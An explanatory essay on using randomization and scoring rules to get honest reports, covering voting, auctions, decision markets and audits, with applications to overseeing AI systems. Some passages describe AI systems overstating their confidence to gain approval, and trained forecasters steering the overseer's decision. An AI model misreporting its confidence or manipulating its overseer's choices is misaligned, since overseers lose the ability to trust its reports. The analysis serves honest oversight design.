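Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared three ways of eliciting probabilities from people online: the quadratic score paid as a lottery, the choice between a bet and a lottery, and simply asking, with no reward for accuracy. Both incentive methods took participants more time and effort than simply asking. The quadratic lottery also systematically produced larger errors, and the bet-or-lottery method reduced accuracy by a smaller amount.

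Participants who were better at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under the bet-or-lottery method, but not under the quadratic lottery. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the blog of the paper's discussion series, people who found the bet-or-lottery method harder often put in more effort, which improved their accuracy. In the version of that method described earlier, a given lie lowers the chance of winning only half as much as it does under the quadratic lottery, so the small penalty for small lies can't fully explain the difference. The difference may arise because the bet-or-lottery method has people compare two chances of winning the same prize, while the quadratic lottery presents a trade-off between two outcomes, which tempts them to hedge.

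Earlier laboratory studies cited by Danz and colleagues had favored incentives over unpaid questions, so the online result may not hold everywhere. Participants in these experiments also gained nothing from persuading the experimenter that an urn was red, so they had little reason to lie, and simply asking them could work well. The results are much weaker evidence about reporters who want the overseer to believe something in particular, and overseers need incentives most with those reporters.

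### Which failures are peculiar to people?

Danz and colleagues roughly divide the false reports that their informed participants made when the odds were not 50%. They attribute 38% to the task itself, because that many would have occurred without the numbers, and 25% to difficulty combining the two chances, because the calculator removed that share. They attribute the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. The division is imprecise because the calculator mainly helped people who did well on a test of reflective thinking, and others may still have misunderstood the payment.

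Confusion about the task and difficulty combining chances are failures of human cognition, and a reporter that calculates well would avoid them. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that people's reports also depend on an uninformative default suggested by the question's design, even when the incentives are sound. Hedging, however, can be a preference instead of a mistake. Better arithmetic would not remove that preference, but a reporter that cares only about its overall chance of winning would have no reason to hedge.

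Because of the payment rule, a small lie barely lowers the chance of winning, and this affects even a reporter that calculates perfectly. Suppose each 10-point increase in the reported probability brings the reporter an outside benefit worth one percentage point of winning chance. Exaggerating by an amount d then brings a benefit worth 0.1 × d but lowers the chance of winning by d², so the reporter does best to exaggerate by 0.05, or 5 points. If the overseer makes the prize twice as valuable to the reporter, the exaggeration falls to 2.5 points, but no finite prize eliminates it.

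## Do truthful rules for voting, allocation and learning preferences need lotteries?

In the problems so far, the reporter described an event that the overseer could later observe. When an overseer asks people what they want, there is no later event to check their answers against, and often no separate reward. The report matters only through the decision it leads to, such as who takes office or where a library goes. Under a truthful rule, no participant can get a decision they prefer by misreporting. Such a rule usually needs chance only when it must also meet another requirement, such as treating participants equally or producing a good outcome.

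### Voting

Suppose five voters choose among A, B and C. The option with the most votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Two voters support A, two support B, and the fifth ranks C first, B second and A last. If the fifth voter honestly votes for C, A and B tie and A wins. The fifth voter can get B, which they prefer to A, by voting for B instead.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting system cannot remove this problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favorite of the possible outcomes. With only two options, a majority vote is truthful,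 because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

A dictatorship is a truthful voting rule because the dictator gets whatever they ask for and nobody else's ballot has any effect, so nobody has a reason to lie. The overseer needs a lottery only if it also wants to treat the voters alike.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out what chance can add. The rules in this paper turn the ballots into a probability for each option. A rule counts as truthful only if a false ranking never raises a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind the true ranking. Gibbard gives two simple examples:

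- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and adopt its first choice. Economists now call this random dictatorship. A voter whose ballot comes out of the hat does best to have put their true favorite first, and the other ballots have no effect.
- Collect the ballots, draw two options at random and use the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. A false ranking matters only if it reverses the two options in the draw, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less.

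Gibbard proved that every truthful rule is a probability mixture of rules that each either let only one voter affect the outcome or let only two options win. If there are three or more options and the overseer also insists that an option never wins when everyone ranks some other option above it, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. If the rule must also treat voters alike, every ballot needs the same chance of being chosen, so the overseer has to draw one at random.

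Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. If 99 of 100 voters want A, random dictatorship still has a 1% chance of choosing something else. It can also miss compromises that everyone would prefer to the lottery. Suppose two voters have opposite favorites, each worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and a third option is worth 0.9 to both. Drawing a ballot at random gives each voter an expected utility of only 0.5. Gibbard proved that every truthful rule except an ordinary dictatorship sometimes produces a lottery that everyone would trade for another. Barbera (1977) showed in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a rule that respects unanimity and leaves only a limited amount to chance is again either manipulable or dictatorial.

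### Placing a facility on a line

These theorems assume that voters might rank the options in any order. An overseer that can rule out some rankings has more truthful rules to choose from. In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2009) study a planner who places a single facility on a street after the people living there report their locations. Each person wants the facility as close as possible, and the planner cannot charge or pay anyone.

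A planner who wants to minimize the total distance can choose the median reported location, a rule that is both optimal and truthful. Someone who lives to the right of the median can move it only by claiming to live to the left of it, which moves the facility farther from them.

Minimizing the longest distance anyone has to travel is harder. If two people live at 0 and 1, the best place is the midpoint, which is 1/2 from each. But the person at 1 can claim to live at 2, which moves the midpoint to 1. The planner could always choose the leftmost reported location instead. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule, but the longest distance is now 1, twice the optimum.

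No fixed truthful rule can guarantee less than twice the optimum. Suppose one did, and that it chose 0.6 when the reports were 0 and 1. (The same argument works for any other point at or to the right of the middle, and points to the left are a mirror image.) Now suppose the two people live at 0 and 0.6. The best longest distance is 0.3, so the rule has to choose a point strictly between them to stay below 0.6. But the person at 0.6 can claim to live at 1, which moves the facility to exactly where they live, so the rule is not truthful.

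A randomized rule does better. Procaccia and Tennenholtz have the planner choose the leftmost location with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. With people at 0 and 1, the longest distance is 1 if the draw selects either end and 1/2 if it selects the midpoint. The average is

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

which is 3/2 times the optimum of 1/2.

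The three probabilities keep people honest. Suppose the person at 1 claims to live at 1 + d, where d is at most 1. The right end moves away by d, and the draw selects it a quarter of the time, so the lie adds d/4 to the person's average distance. The midpoint moves closer by d/2, and the draw selects it half the time, so the lie also subtracts d/4. The two effects cancel. If the midpoint had a higher probability, exaggerating would reduce the person's average distance.

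Procaccia and Tennenholtz also prove that no truthful rule, randomized or not, can guarantee a longest distance below 3/2 times the optimum. If two people are at 0 and 1, their distances from any point add up to at least 1, so at least one of them, say the person at 1, has an average distance of 1/2 or more. If that person reported 2 instead, the facility would still have to be at least 1/2 from 1 on average, or they would gain by lying. But 1 is the midpoint between 0 and 2, where the longest distance is 1, and each unit away from the midpoint adds a unit to that distance. When people really are at 0 and 2, the longest distance under the rule therefore averages at least 3/2, while the optimum is 1.

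Fixed rules can also get honest reports here, but they give worse results than randomized ones. This advantage of randomness depends on the ban on payments. If the planner could charge each person the distance by which their report moves the optimal location, it could always choose the midpoint and still get honest reports. Without payments, randomness also helps in some related problems. With two facilities to place, Procaccia and Tennenholtz find that fixed truthful rules can guarantee no better than 2, while a randomized one guarantees 5/3. When one facility already exists and the planner adds another, *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) proves that 2 is again the best guarantee for fixed rules, and that no randomized rule can do better than about 1.5.

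### Honest for every draw, or only on average

If the person at 1 knew that the draw would select the midpoint, they would claim to live at 2. Under random dictatorship, a voter who knew which ballot would be drawn would still have no reason to lie. *Optimal Bi-Valued Auctions* (Ben-Zwi and Newman, 2011) gives the standard names for these two kinds of rule. A universally truthful rule picks at random among fixed rules that are each truthful, so honesty is best for every draw. A rule that is truthful in expectation makes honesty best only on average over the draws.

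Under a universally truthful rule, the overseer could reveal the draw before anyone reports, and participants don't need to know or believe the odds. A rule that is truthful only on average requires an unpredictable draw with known odds. If the draw changes how much a participant gets, the rule also requires participants to be risk neutral.

Under the facility rule, exaggerating by d creates a 1/4 chance that the facility is d farther away and a 1/2 chance that it is d/2 closer. These effects cancel only if every extra unit of distance is equally bad. If long distances are disproportionately bad for the person at 1, with a cost equal to the square of the distance, the expected cost is 0.375 for an honest report and 0.333 for claiming to live at 4/3. If the cost is instead the square root of the distance, the expected cost is about 0.60 for an honest report and 0.50 for claiming to live at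 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz avoid both problems by defining a person's cost as their expected distance, which assumes risk neutrality.

Truthfulness on average doesn't always require this assumption. When the quadratic score is paid as a lottery, there is only one prize, so the reporter's attitude to risk has no effect. But honesty is not best for every draw, because a reporter who knew that the draw required a score of only 0.7 could report 0.5 and be sure of winning. In Karni's choice between a bet and a lottery, honesty is best for every draw, so the overseer could announce the drawn number in advance.

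### Auctions where unequal treatment replaces chance

A seller of software can supply any number of copies at almost no extra cost. To keep buyers honest about what a copy is worth to them, the seller has to offer each buyer a price that doesn't depend on that buyer's bid. A natural fixed rule is to offer each buyer the single price that would earn the most from the other buyers.

*Derandomization of Auctions* (Aggarwal, Fiat and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the seller loses most of the possible revenue by offering each buyer the price that would earn the most from the other buyers. Ten buyers value a copy at 10 and ninety value it at 1, so a uniform price of either 1 or 10 would earn 100. For a high-value buyer, the others are nine high and ninety low. A price of 1 would earn 99 from them and a price of 10 only 90, so this buyer gets a copy for 1. For a low-value buyer, the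 others are ten high and eighty-nine low. A price of 10 would earn 100 from them and a price of 1 only 99, so the seller asks for 10 and the buyer refuses. Only the ten high-value buyers pay, at 1 each, so the total revenue is 10.

Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues found in *Competitive Auctions* that several randomized auctions are truthful and always earn a reasonable share of what the best uniform price would. One splits the bidders into two groups at random, finds the best price for each group and offers it to the other. Auctions without randomness cannot match this if they treat all bidders alike. Suppose bids can only be high or low. The price such an auction offers a buyer then depends only on how many of the others bid high. To earn well both when almost everyone bids low and when almost everyone bids high, the auction has to switch from the low price to the high price once that count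 reaches some threshold. If the total number of high bids equals the threshold, each low bidder is offered the high price and doesn't buy, while each high bidder has one fewer high bid among the others and pays only the low price.

The proof assumes that the auction treats bidders alike, so it does not show that randomness is essential. Aggarwal and colleagues showed how to replace any randomized auction for such goods with a deterministic one that keeps about a quarter of its guaranteed revenue. The deterministic auction numbers the bidders and uses their positions on the list instead of coin tosses.

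The construction comes from puzzles about hats. Suppose two players each wear a red or blue hat, see only the other's hat and have to guess the color of their own. If both follow the same fixed rule, both will be wrong for some combination of hats. If one player guesses the color they see and the other guesses the opposite, exactly one of them will be right for every combination. In an auction, a buyer's own bid is like a player's own hat, because the rule has to set that buyer's price without using that bid. The rule therefore coordinates prices by giving different buyers different formulas.

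When an auction treats bidders unequally, two people who bid the same amount may face different prices, and buyers may try to misrepresent who they are. The revenue guarantee also allows an additional loss of up to some multiple of the highest bid. Ben-Zwi and Newman explain that without this allowance, randomized auctions can still guarantee a constant share of the revenue from the best uniform price that sells at least two copies, but fixed auctions cannot. With the allowance, they construct a fixed auction for goods that every bidder values at one of two known amounts, and its worst-case loss grows no faster than that of the best randomized auction.

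A dictatorship also replaces chance with unequal treatment, since it gives one voter all the power. Few voters would accept that, but a seller might be willing to charge different prices to avoid a lottery.

### Paying for one question drawn at random

Researchers often want to know how someone would choose in several situations. An Ohio State University overview of work by Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy gives the example of asking a participant to choose between an apple and a left shoe, and between a banana and a right shoe. Most people would prefer either fruit to a single shoe. But if the participant receives both chosen items, they can get a usable pair of shoes by choosing the shoe each time.

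Drawing one question at random and giving participants only the item they chose in that question removes the incentive to lie, because nobody can end up with both shoes. Someone who answers "apple" and "right shoe" gets the same apple as an honest participant if the first question is drawn, but gets a useless shoe instead of a banana if the second is drawn. An overseer could use the same method to ask an AI system what it prefers.

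In *Incentives in Experiments* (2018), Azrieli, Chambers and Healy prove that paying for one randomly drawn question produces honest answers as long as participants never choose a set of answers when another set would be at least as good for every draw and better for some. This assumption is weak, since participants don't have to follow expected utility theory or agree with the researcher about the odds. If the researcher can assume nothing more, no other method guarantees honest answers. A researcher who knew that the rewards did not affect each other's value could safely pay for every answer, so the need for chance comes from not knowing how the rewards combine.

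The researcher can learn more by assuming that participants accept the stated odds. In *Coarse Preference Elicitation*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019) consider asking someone only which of several items they like least. The researcher can then give them one of the other items, each with the same chance. Someone who names a different item loses a chance of getting that item and gains an equal chance of getting their least favorite, so honesty is best for any attitude to risk.

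This stops working if the person distrusts the draw. Suppose someone likes A best, then B, then C. If they name C as the worst, a coin toss gives them A on heads and B on tails. If they name B, it gives them C on heads and A on tails. Someone convinced that the coin will land tails will falsely name B to get A.

Some questions have no truthful rule even with a trusted lottery. Azrieli and colleagues show that this is true of asking someone only which of three items they rank in the middle. A truthful rule would have to make "B" the best answer both for someone who ranks A first and C last and for someone who ranks C first and A last, but any change in the odds that attracts one puts off the other. The researcher can still find the middle item by asking for the whole ranking, drawing two items at random and giving the person the one they ranked higher.

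The draw must also determine what the person ends up with. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (Kaji, 2026) studies experiments in which people report a preferred treatment before a random assignment. Making the treatment they report even slightly more likely gives them a strict reason to name their true favorite. But if they can switch after the assignment, no choice of odds gives them a strict reason to rank the remaining treatments honestly.

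## When does honest advice require leaving the decision partly to chance?

An overseer that asks for advice wants to know what would happen under each available action, but it can carry out only one. If it always picks the action with the best forecast, nobody learns whether the other forecasts were accurate. A reporter can therefore lie about an action without risking its score, as long as the lie makes the overseer reject that action.

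*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The company gathers forecasts through a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Participants take turns revising a public forecast for each investment, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves the score. The company pays nothing for forecasts about the investment it rejects.

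Suppose the current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last participant agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If they say so, the company chooses wind. They then earn 0, because their correction to the solar forecast isn't rewarded and they didn't correct the wind forecast.

They can do better by correcting the solar forecast and also claiming that wind has no chance at all. The company then chooses solar and pays for the correction. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic score with twice the usual penalty, 1 − 2(r − x)², so moving the forecast from 2/3 to the 1/3 they believe earns the advisers 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 on average. The company makes the worse investment and never finds out that the claim about wind was false.

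A lone reporter can have a similar incentive without a market. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The second is worse but easier to predict. Under the usual quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores 0.75 on average if the overseer chooses the first action and 0.8125 if it chooses the second. The reporter can therefore raise its expected score by claiming that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, so that the overseer chooses the second.

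### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose the final forecasts lead the company to rule out solar, and two participants agree about wind but disagree about solar. Because the company will never test solar, any given report has the same expected score for both participants. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it must be dishonest for at least one of them.

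With only one reporter, the overseer can sometimes rule out an action and still get honest forecasts. But this works only for exceptional forecasts, and each of them has others arbitrarily close to it that require every action to have some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception is useful in practice.

Choosing at random is not enough by itself. If the company follows the forecasts 99% of the time, participants still care mostly about their score on the favored investment. The company also has to divide each score by the probability of the action it carried out. If action a has probability q(a) and a forecast about it has an expected score of s(a), the expected payment is

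Σ q(a) × s(a)/q(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so participants expect to earn what they would if the company could test every action. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant is unlikely to pick, unless those questions count for proportionally more.

Suppose the company chooses the investment with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The honest participant now expects 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, even though the company will probably choose wind. A participant who also lies about wind still expects 2/9 from solar but loses 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on wind, for a total of about −0.10.

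### The price of a 1% chance

The honest participant's 2/9 comes entirely from rare events. In 99 cases out of 100, the company chooses wind and the participant earns nothing. In the remaining case, the company chooses solar and multiplies the score by 100, so the participant gains 66.7 if solar loses money and loses 66.7 if it makes a profit. If solar had only one chance in 10,000, the gain or loss would be 6,667. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) warns that small probabilities cause high variance in rewards and large worst-case losses for the overseer. Large, rare rewards are also harder for an AI system to learn from.

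These large scores conflict with lottery payments, because a chance of winning can't exceed 1. If the overseer has a 1% chance of testing an action and divides a quadratic score between 0 and 1 by that chance, the score can reach 100. The overseer then has to divide every score by 100 to turn it into a chance of winning a prize. As a result, misstating a probability by 10 percentage points for one action lowers the reporter's chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points, compared with one percentage point for an ordinary forecast. An overseer that doesn't know the reporter's attitude to risk and rarely tests each action can therefore offer only a tiny incentive for honesty about each one.

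The overseer also has to carry out bad actions on purpose. If the wrong investment loses $30 million more than the right one on average, a 1% chance of making it costs $300,000 per decision. Reducing the chance to 0.1% lowers the cost to $30,000 but makes the rare scores ten times larger. If the action could kill people, even a very small chance may be unacceptable.

After receiving the forecasts, the overseer would rather take the best action than follow the random draw. Chen and colleagues call the commitment to follow the draw "possibly noncredible". If reporters expect the overseer to break that commitment, they can again lie safely about the actions they want rejected.

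### Paying for results

The overseer can avoid the random choice by asking only which action to take. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company choosing an investment offer one expert a percentage of the realized profit. The expert then wants the company to make the best investment, so the company can follow the expert's recommendation. This approach works for any overseer that maximizes expected value, and for some others.

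The overseer can also learn how good the recommended action is. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the suitable payment rules all work by giving or selling the reporter shares in the project. Suppose a full share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the price per share rises steadily from zero for the first sliver to $1 for the last. A reporter who believes wind has a 0.4 chance of success buys 40% of a share. This costs 8 cents and pays 16 cents on average, for an expected profit of 8 cents. If it recommended solar, with its 1/3 chance, it would buy a third of a share and expect a profit of only 5.6 cents. It therefore recommends wind, and the size of its purchase reveals its estimate of 0.4.

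A reporter who buys a fraction r of the share earns rx − r²/2, which equals half of x − (r − x)². The term (r − x)² is the quadratic penalty, and x is a bonus for success that prevents the reporter from preferring a predictable failure.

An overseer may want more detail than this, such as the probability of each possible level of profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can strictly reward accuracy about such detail without sometimes encouraging a bad recommendation. For example, the best action might lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. A quadratic score for predicting the exact outcome would average 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the other.

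Paying for results also gives the overseer no forecasts for the actions it rejects, and it requires a measure of how good each outcome is. Hudson objects that such a measure is often hard to specify, and that the outcome may change what the overseer wants or its ability to report honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that if several reporters hold shares, the rules must stop them from betting against the project, because they could otherwise profit from its failure.

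### Scoring without a random choice

Another approach is to score forecasts against something that the overseer will see whatever it decides. Wang and Pfeiffer consider an overseer that has its own noisy evidence about an action and asks reporters to predict that evidence. In their simulations, the overseer's signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. A reporter who believes the action has a 0.8 chance of success should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability

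0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

The overseer can score this forecast without carrying out the action, so it can always choose the best action. But the incentive to be honest is weaker, because a 10-point lie about success changes the forecast of the signal by only 3.3 points. Under the quadratic score, the penalty is then a ninth as large.

This method requires evidence that is independent of the reporters' own and has a known relationship to success. If reporters know that the company's market research is too optimistic about solar, the score rewards them for predicting the research, including its mistake. An overseer with no evidence of its own can offer one reporter a share of the profit and score the others against that reporter's signal, but this works only if the reporters don't collude.

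Hudson has two or more forecasters compete. The overseer believes the most favorable forecast for each action and chooses the action that then looks best. Each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable action tends to raise every forecaster's accuracy score, so no forecaster gains an advantage by steering the overseer toward one.

In the earlier example, suppose one of two forecasters says the 50% action has a 20% chance, while its rival is honest. The overseer still chooses that action, and the liar scores 0.09 less than the rival. If the liar instead claims that the 25% action has a 60% chance, the overseer chooses it and the liar scores about 0.12 less. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer chooses the best action and all forecasters are honest about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this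 kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee this result.

The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities, which removes much of the reason to consult several of them. The forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about rejected actions. If the overseer wants accurate forecasts for some of these actions, it can randomize among the ones it finds acceptable and still give the dangerous ones no chance.

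Hudson also trained small neural networks to make forecasts in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training directly rewarded the networks for any accuracy they gained by influencing the decision. Without competition, the networks learned to steer the overseer toward predictable actions, their average accuracy across all actions dropped sharply, and the overseer's results stopped improving. Training with zero-sum competition prevented this. It also removed the behavior from a network that had already learned it, even though both competing forecasts came from the same network.

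Reporters' uncertainty about one another can sometimes replace the random choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) studies a lender that asks people which members of their community would repay a loan. Suppose there is one loan, and a market currently gives two borrowers repayment chances of 0.8 and 0.6. A participant who believes the chances are 0.9 and 0.89 earns the most by leaving the first forecast alone and raising the second to 0.89, because that is the larger correction. The loan then goes to the slightly worse borrower.

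If everyone reports at the same time, no participant knows whom the others will favor. From each participant's point of view, every borrower may therefore have some chance of a loan, even though the lender follows a fixed rule. York and colleagues show that, with suitable payments, this uncertainty can make honesty strictly best. Participants who can predict one another's answers lack this uncertainty, which could be a problem for an overseer that consults several copies of the same AI system.

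### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. Hudson gives the examples of inflation forecasts that change how consumers behave and crime forecasts that change where the police go.

Suppose that publishing a forecast r makes the probability of an event 0.2 + 0.6r. A forecast of 0.5 is then accurate, and scores 0.75 on average under the quadratic score. A forecast of 1 raises the true probability to 0.8 and scores 0.80 on average. The forecaster does better by claiming certainty, even though the claim is wrong and makes the event more likely. When the accurate forecast is 0.6 instead of 0.5, even a slight influence in the same direction means that some exaggeration raises the expected score.

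The overseer can ask for a separate forecast for each way it might respond. The forecast then affects the outcome only by influencing which response the overseer chooses, and zero-sum competition can remove the incentive to manipulate that choice. However, the responses must be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about individual dishes. A forecast that the professor will not enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true.

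A random draw can also help if the overseer can keep forecasts secret. The overseer can lock away a randomly chosen share of them until the outcomes are known, score only those, and use the rest. Since the reporter doesn't know which forecasts the overseer will use, its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This is useful for a question like "How many patients will need a bed if we take no action?" but not for predicting the effects of publication.

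### When the reporter wants a particular decision

The decision market assumes that participants care only about their scores. If a reporter also wants a certain decision, full support does not make it honest. Take the earlier reporter who believes an action has a 0.6 chance of success and values approval at 0.04, while the overseer's threshold is 0.7. Suppose the overseer approves 99% of reports at or above the threshold and 1% of those below it. Claiming 0.7 still gains the reporter 0.98 × 0.04 ≈ 0.039 from the higher chance of approval and lowers its expected score by only 0.01.

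Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes cancelling this interest by subtracting from the score whatever the decision is worth to the reporter. In his example, a mayor asks for a weather forecast before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. In the approval example, the overseer would subtract 0.04 from the reporter's score whenever the overseer approves. The reporter then gains nothing from approval itself, so an ordinary proper score keeps it honest under a fixed decision rule.

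The overseer has to know how much the decision is worth to the reporter. If it charges 0.03 for approval that is worth 0.04, the reporter still gains 0.01 from approval, so it overstates beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 to get it. If the overseer charges 0.05, the reporter understates beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8 to avoid approval. Boutilier proves general limits on such errors. The lies occur near the threshold, where a wrong decision harms the overseer least.

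Lovén and Tarkoma study a setting where an AI system's stated confidence also gets it permission to act. The overseer cannot make this charge there. The system has no money, and earlier training may already have fixed its rewards, so the overseer controls only the approval rule.

Suppose a successful action is worth 6 to the overseer, a failed one is worth −4, and withholding approval is worth 0. The overseer then wants to approve every action with more than a 0.4 chance of success. If the chance of approval rises linearly with the reported confidence, the system will exaggerate its confidence by the same amount whatever it believes, except when its report is near 0 or 1. The overseer could subtract that amount to recover the belief, but it would still approve some bad proposals and refuse some good ones because the chance of approval rises gradually.

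Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, as long as approval is not worth too much to the system, the best approval rule is never a straight line and always gives some systems a reason to overstate. The overseer can allow for this by raising the threshold, as in the earlier move from 0.7 to 0.9, until claiming it costs a system with a break-even belief exactly what approval is worth. Lovén and Tarkoma call this threshold the reserve. With the quadratic score,

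reserve = break-even probability + √(value of approval / weight on accuracy).

If that ratio is 0.09, the reserve is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Every belief between 0.4 and 0.7 then leads to a report of 0.7, and all other beliefs lead to honest reports. The rule sorts proposals perfectly, no matter how common good and bad ones are.

The overseer could keep the chance of approval at zero up to a report of 0.55 and then raise it in a straight line to 1 at 0.7, instead of having it jump suddenly at 0.7. This rule allows random outcomes, but no system has a reason to make a report between 0.55 and 0.7, where the outcome is uncertain. If the chance of approval rises slightly more slowly, the sorting is only slightly worse.

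Chance becomes useful when the value of approval is too high. In this example, a system with a 0.4 belief loses only 0.6² = 0.36 even if it claims certainty. If the ratio is 0.72, systems with lower beliefs will also claim certainty, and no threshold can separate them from systems with beliefs above 0.4. The overseer can approve a random half of the systems that claim certainty and refuse everyone else. This halves the expected value of approval, so only systems with beliefs above 0.4 claim certainty. The overseer again approves no bad proposals, but it refuses half of the good ones.

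### Does the overseer need the honest number?

An overseer that only has to approve or refuse can tolerate this exaggeration, but other people may rely on the number itself. Lovén and Tarkoma's examples are a triage score that a clinician also reads, forecasts that someone will average, and reports that determine an insurance premium. Nobody can correct such a number afterward, because a report of 0.7 could reflect any belief from 0.4 to 0.7. If beliefs in that range are equally common, actions with a reported 70% chance of success will succeed only about 55% of the time.

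To set the threshold, the overseer has to know the ratio of the weight the system gives approval to the weight it gives accuracy, which depends on its training. If the overseer assumes a ratio of 0.09 and the true ratio is 0.16, a threshold of 0.7 will admit every system with a belief above 0.3. If the true ratio is 0.04, the overseer will refuse proposals with chances between 0.4 and 0.5. A single threshold cannot perfectly sort systems with different ratios. Developers can reduce the problem by giving accuracy more weight in training, which brings the threshold closer to the break-even probability.

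The threshold works only if systems exaggerate as predicted. A system that always states its actual belief would report 0.5 for a proposal with a 50% chance of success, and the overseer would reject the proposal despite wanting to approve it. The rule therefore disadvantages honest systems, and an overseer that trained systems to be honest would have to lower the threshold.

The model also scores every report, including those about actions that the overseer refuses to approve. This is possible if, say, a person carries out the action instead and everyone can see the result. Otherwise the overseer again has forecasts that nobody tests. York and colleagues consider a lender that requires a 0.6 chance of repayment and asks one person who has no stake in the loan. If the lender pays a score only when it makes the loan, someone who believes the chance is 0.5 will claim slightly more than 0.6 to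 get paid. The lender can prevent this by paying a fixed 0.52 when it refuses, which is what someone who believes 0.6 would expect to earn by reporting honestly. The person who believes 0.5 would expect only 0.48 from exaggerating, so they let the lender refuse. However, every report below 0.6 earns the same payment, so the lender learns only that the chance of repayment is below 0.6.

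## When must checks be unpredictable?

Sometimes an overseer can check whether a report is true, but checking takes resources. A tax office can go through a company's books, and a programmer can rerun a test that an AI system claims to have passed. The overseer wants to remove the incentive to lie with as few checks as possible.

Suppose a lie is worth 1 to the reporter if the overseer doesn't check it, and costs the reporter 4 if the overseer does. An honest report is worth 0. If the overseer checks with probability q, the average value of a lie is

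(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q.

Lying stops paying once q reaches 1/5, so checking slightly more than 20% of reports is enough.

Now suppose that each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and each undetected lie lowers it by 10. If the overseer always checks, the reporter will be honest, and the overseer would do better to skip the check. If the overseer never checks, the reporter will lie, and the overseer would do better to check. Economists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The overseer checks a random 20% of reports, so the reporter can expect the same payoff from lying as from honesty. The reporter lies at random 10% of the time, so each check prevents an expected loss of 1, and the overseer does equally well whether or not it checks.

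Raising the penalty does not reduce lying in this equilibrium. If the penalty for a detected lie rises from 4 to 9, the overseer needs to check only 10% of reports, but the reporter still lies 10% of the time. The rate of lying depends on the overseer's payoffs, because it has to be just high enough to make checking worthwhile.

An overseer that can commit to a rule does much better. If it commits to checking a random 21% of reports, the reporter is always honest and the overseer loses an average of 0.21 per report. Without commitment it loses 1 per report, the same as if it checked everything. Committing to check every report would also keep the reporter honest, so a committed overseer needs randomness only to reduce its losses.

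With commitment, a harsher penalty does save money. If the penalty for a detected lie is 99, the overseer needs to check only slightly more than 1% of reports. But a check can only show whether a report is true, so the penalty also falls on reporters who made an honest mistake. The overseer may also be unable to take that much from the reporter.

### Auditing every bad report, or only some

Economists worked out much of this theory by studying loans. An entrepreneur borrows money for a project, and only the entrepreneur learns how much it earned unless the investor pays for an audit. *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad* (Menichini and Simmons, 2008) describes two phases of this research. In the first, Robert Townsend (1979) considered only fixed rules. Under the best of these, the investor audits every report of earnings below some level and no report above it. This resembles ordinary debt, where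 the lender investigates only borrowers who default.

Kim Border and Joel Sobel in 1987, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, pointed out that auditing every default is unnecessarily expensive. Suppose the project earns 100 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, and the entrepreneur has to repay 60 after a good year and 20 after a bad one. Falsely claiming a bad year saves 40, but if an audit exposes the lie, the investor takes the whole 100. If the investor audits a share m of bad-year reports, a liar pays

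100m + 20(1 − m)

on average. This equals the honest repayment of 60 when m is 1/2. The investor can therefore audit half of the bad-year reports instead of all of them. It never has to audit good-year reports, because nobody gains by claiming to have earned more.

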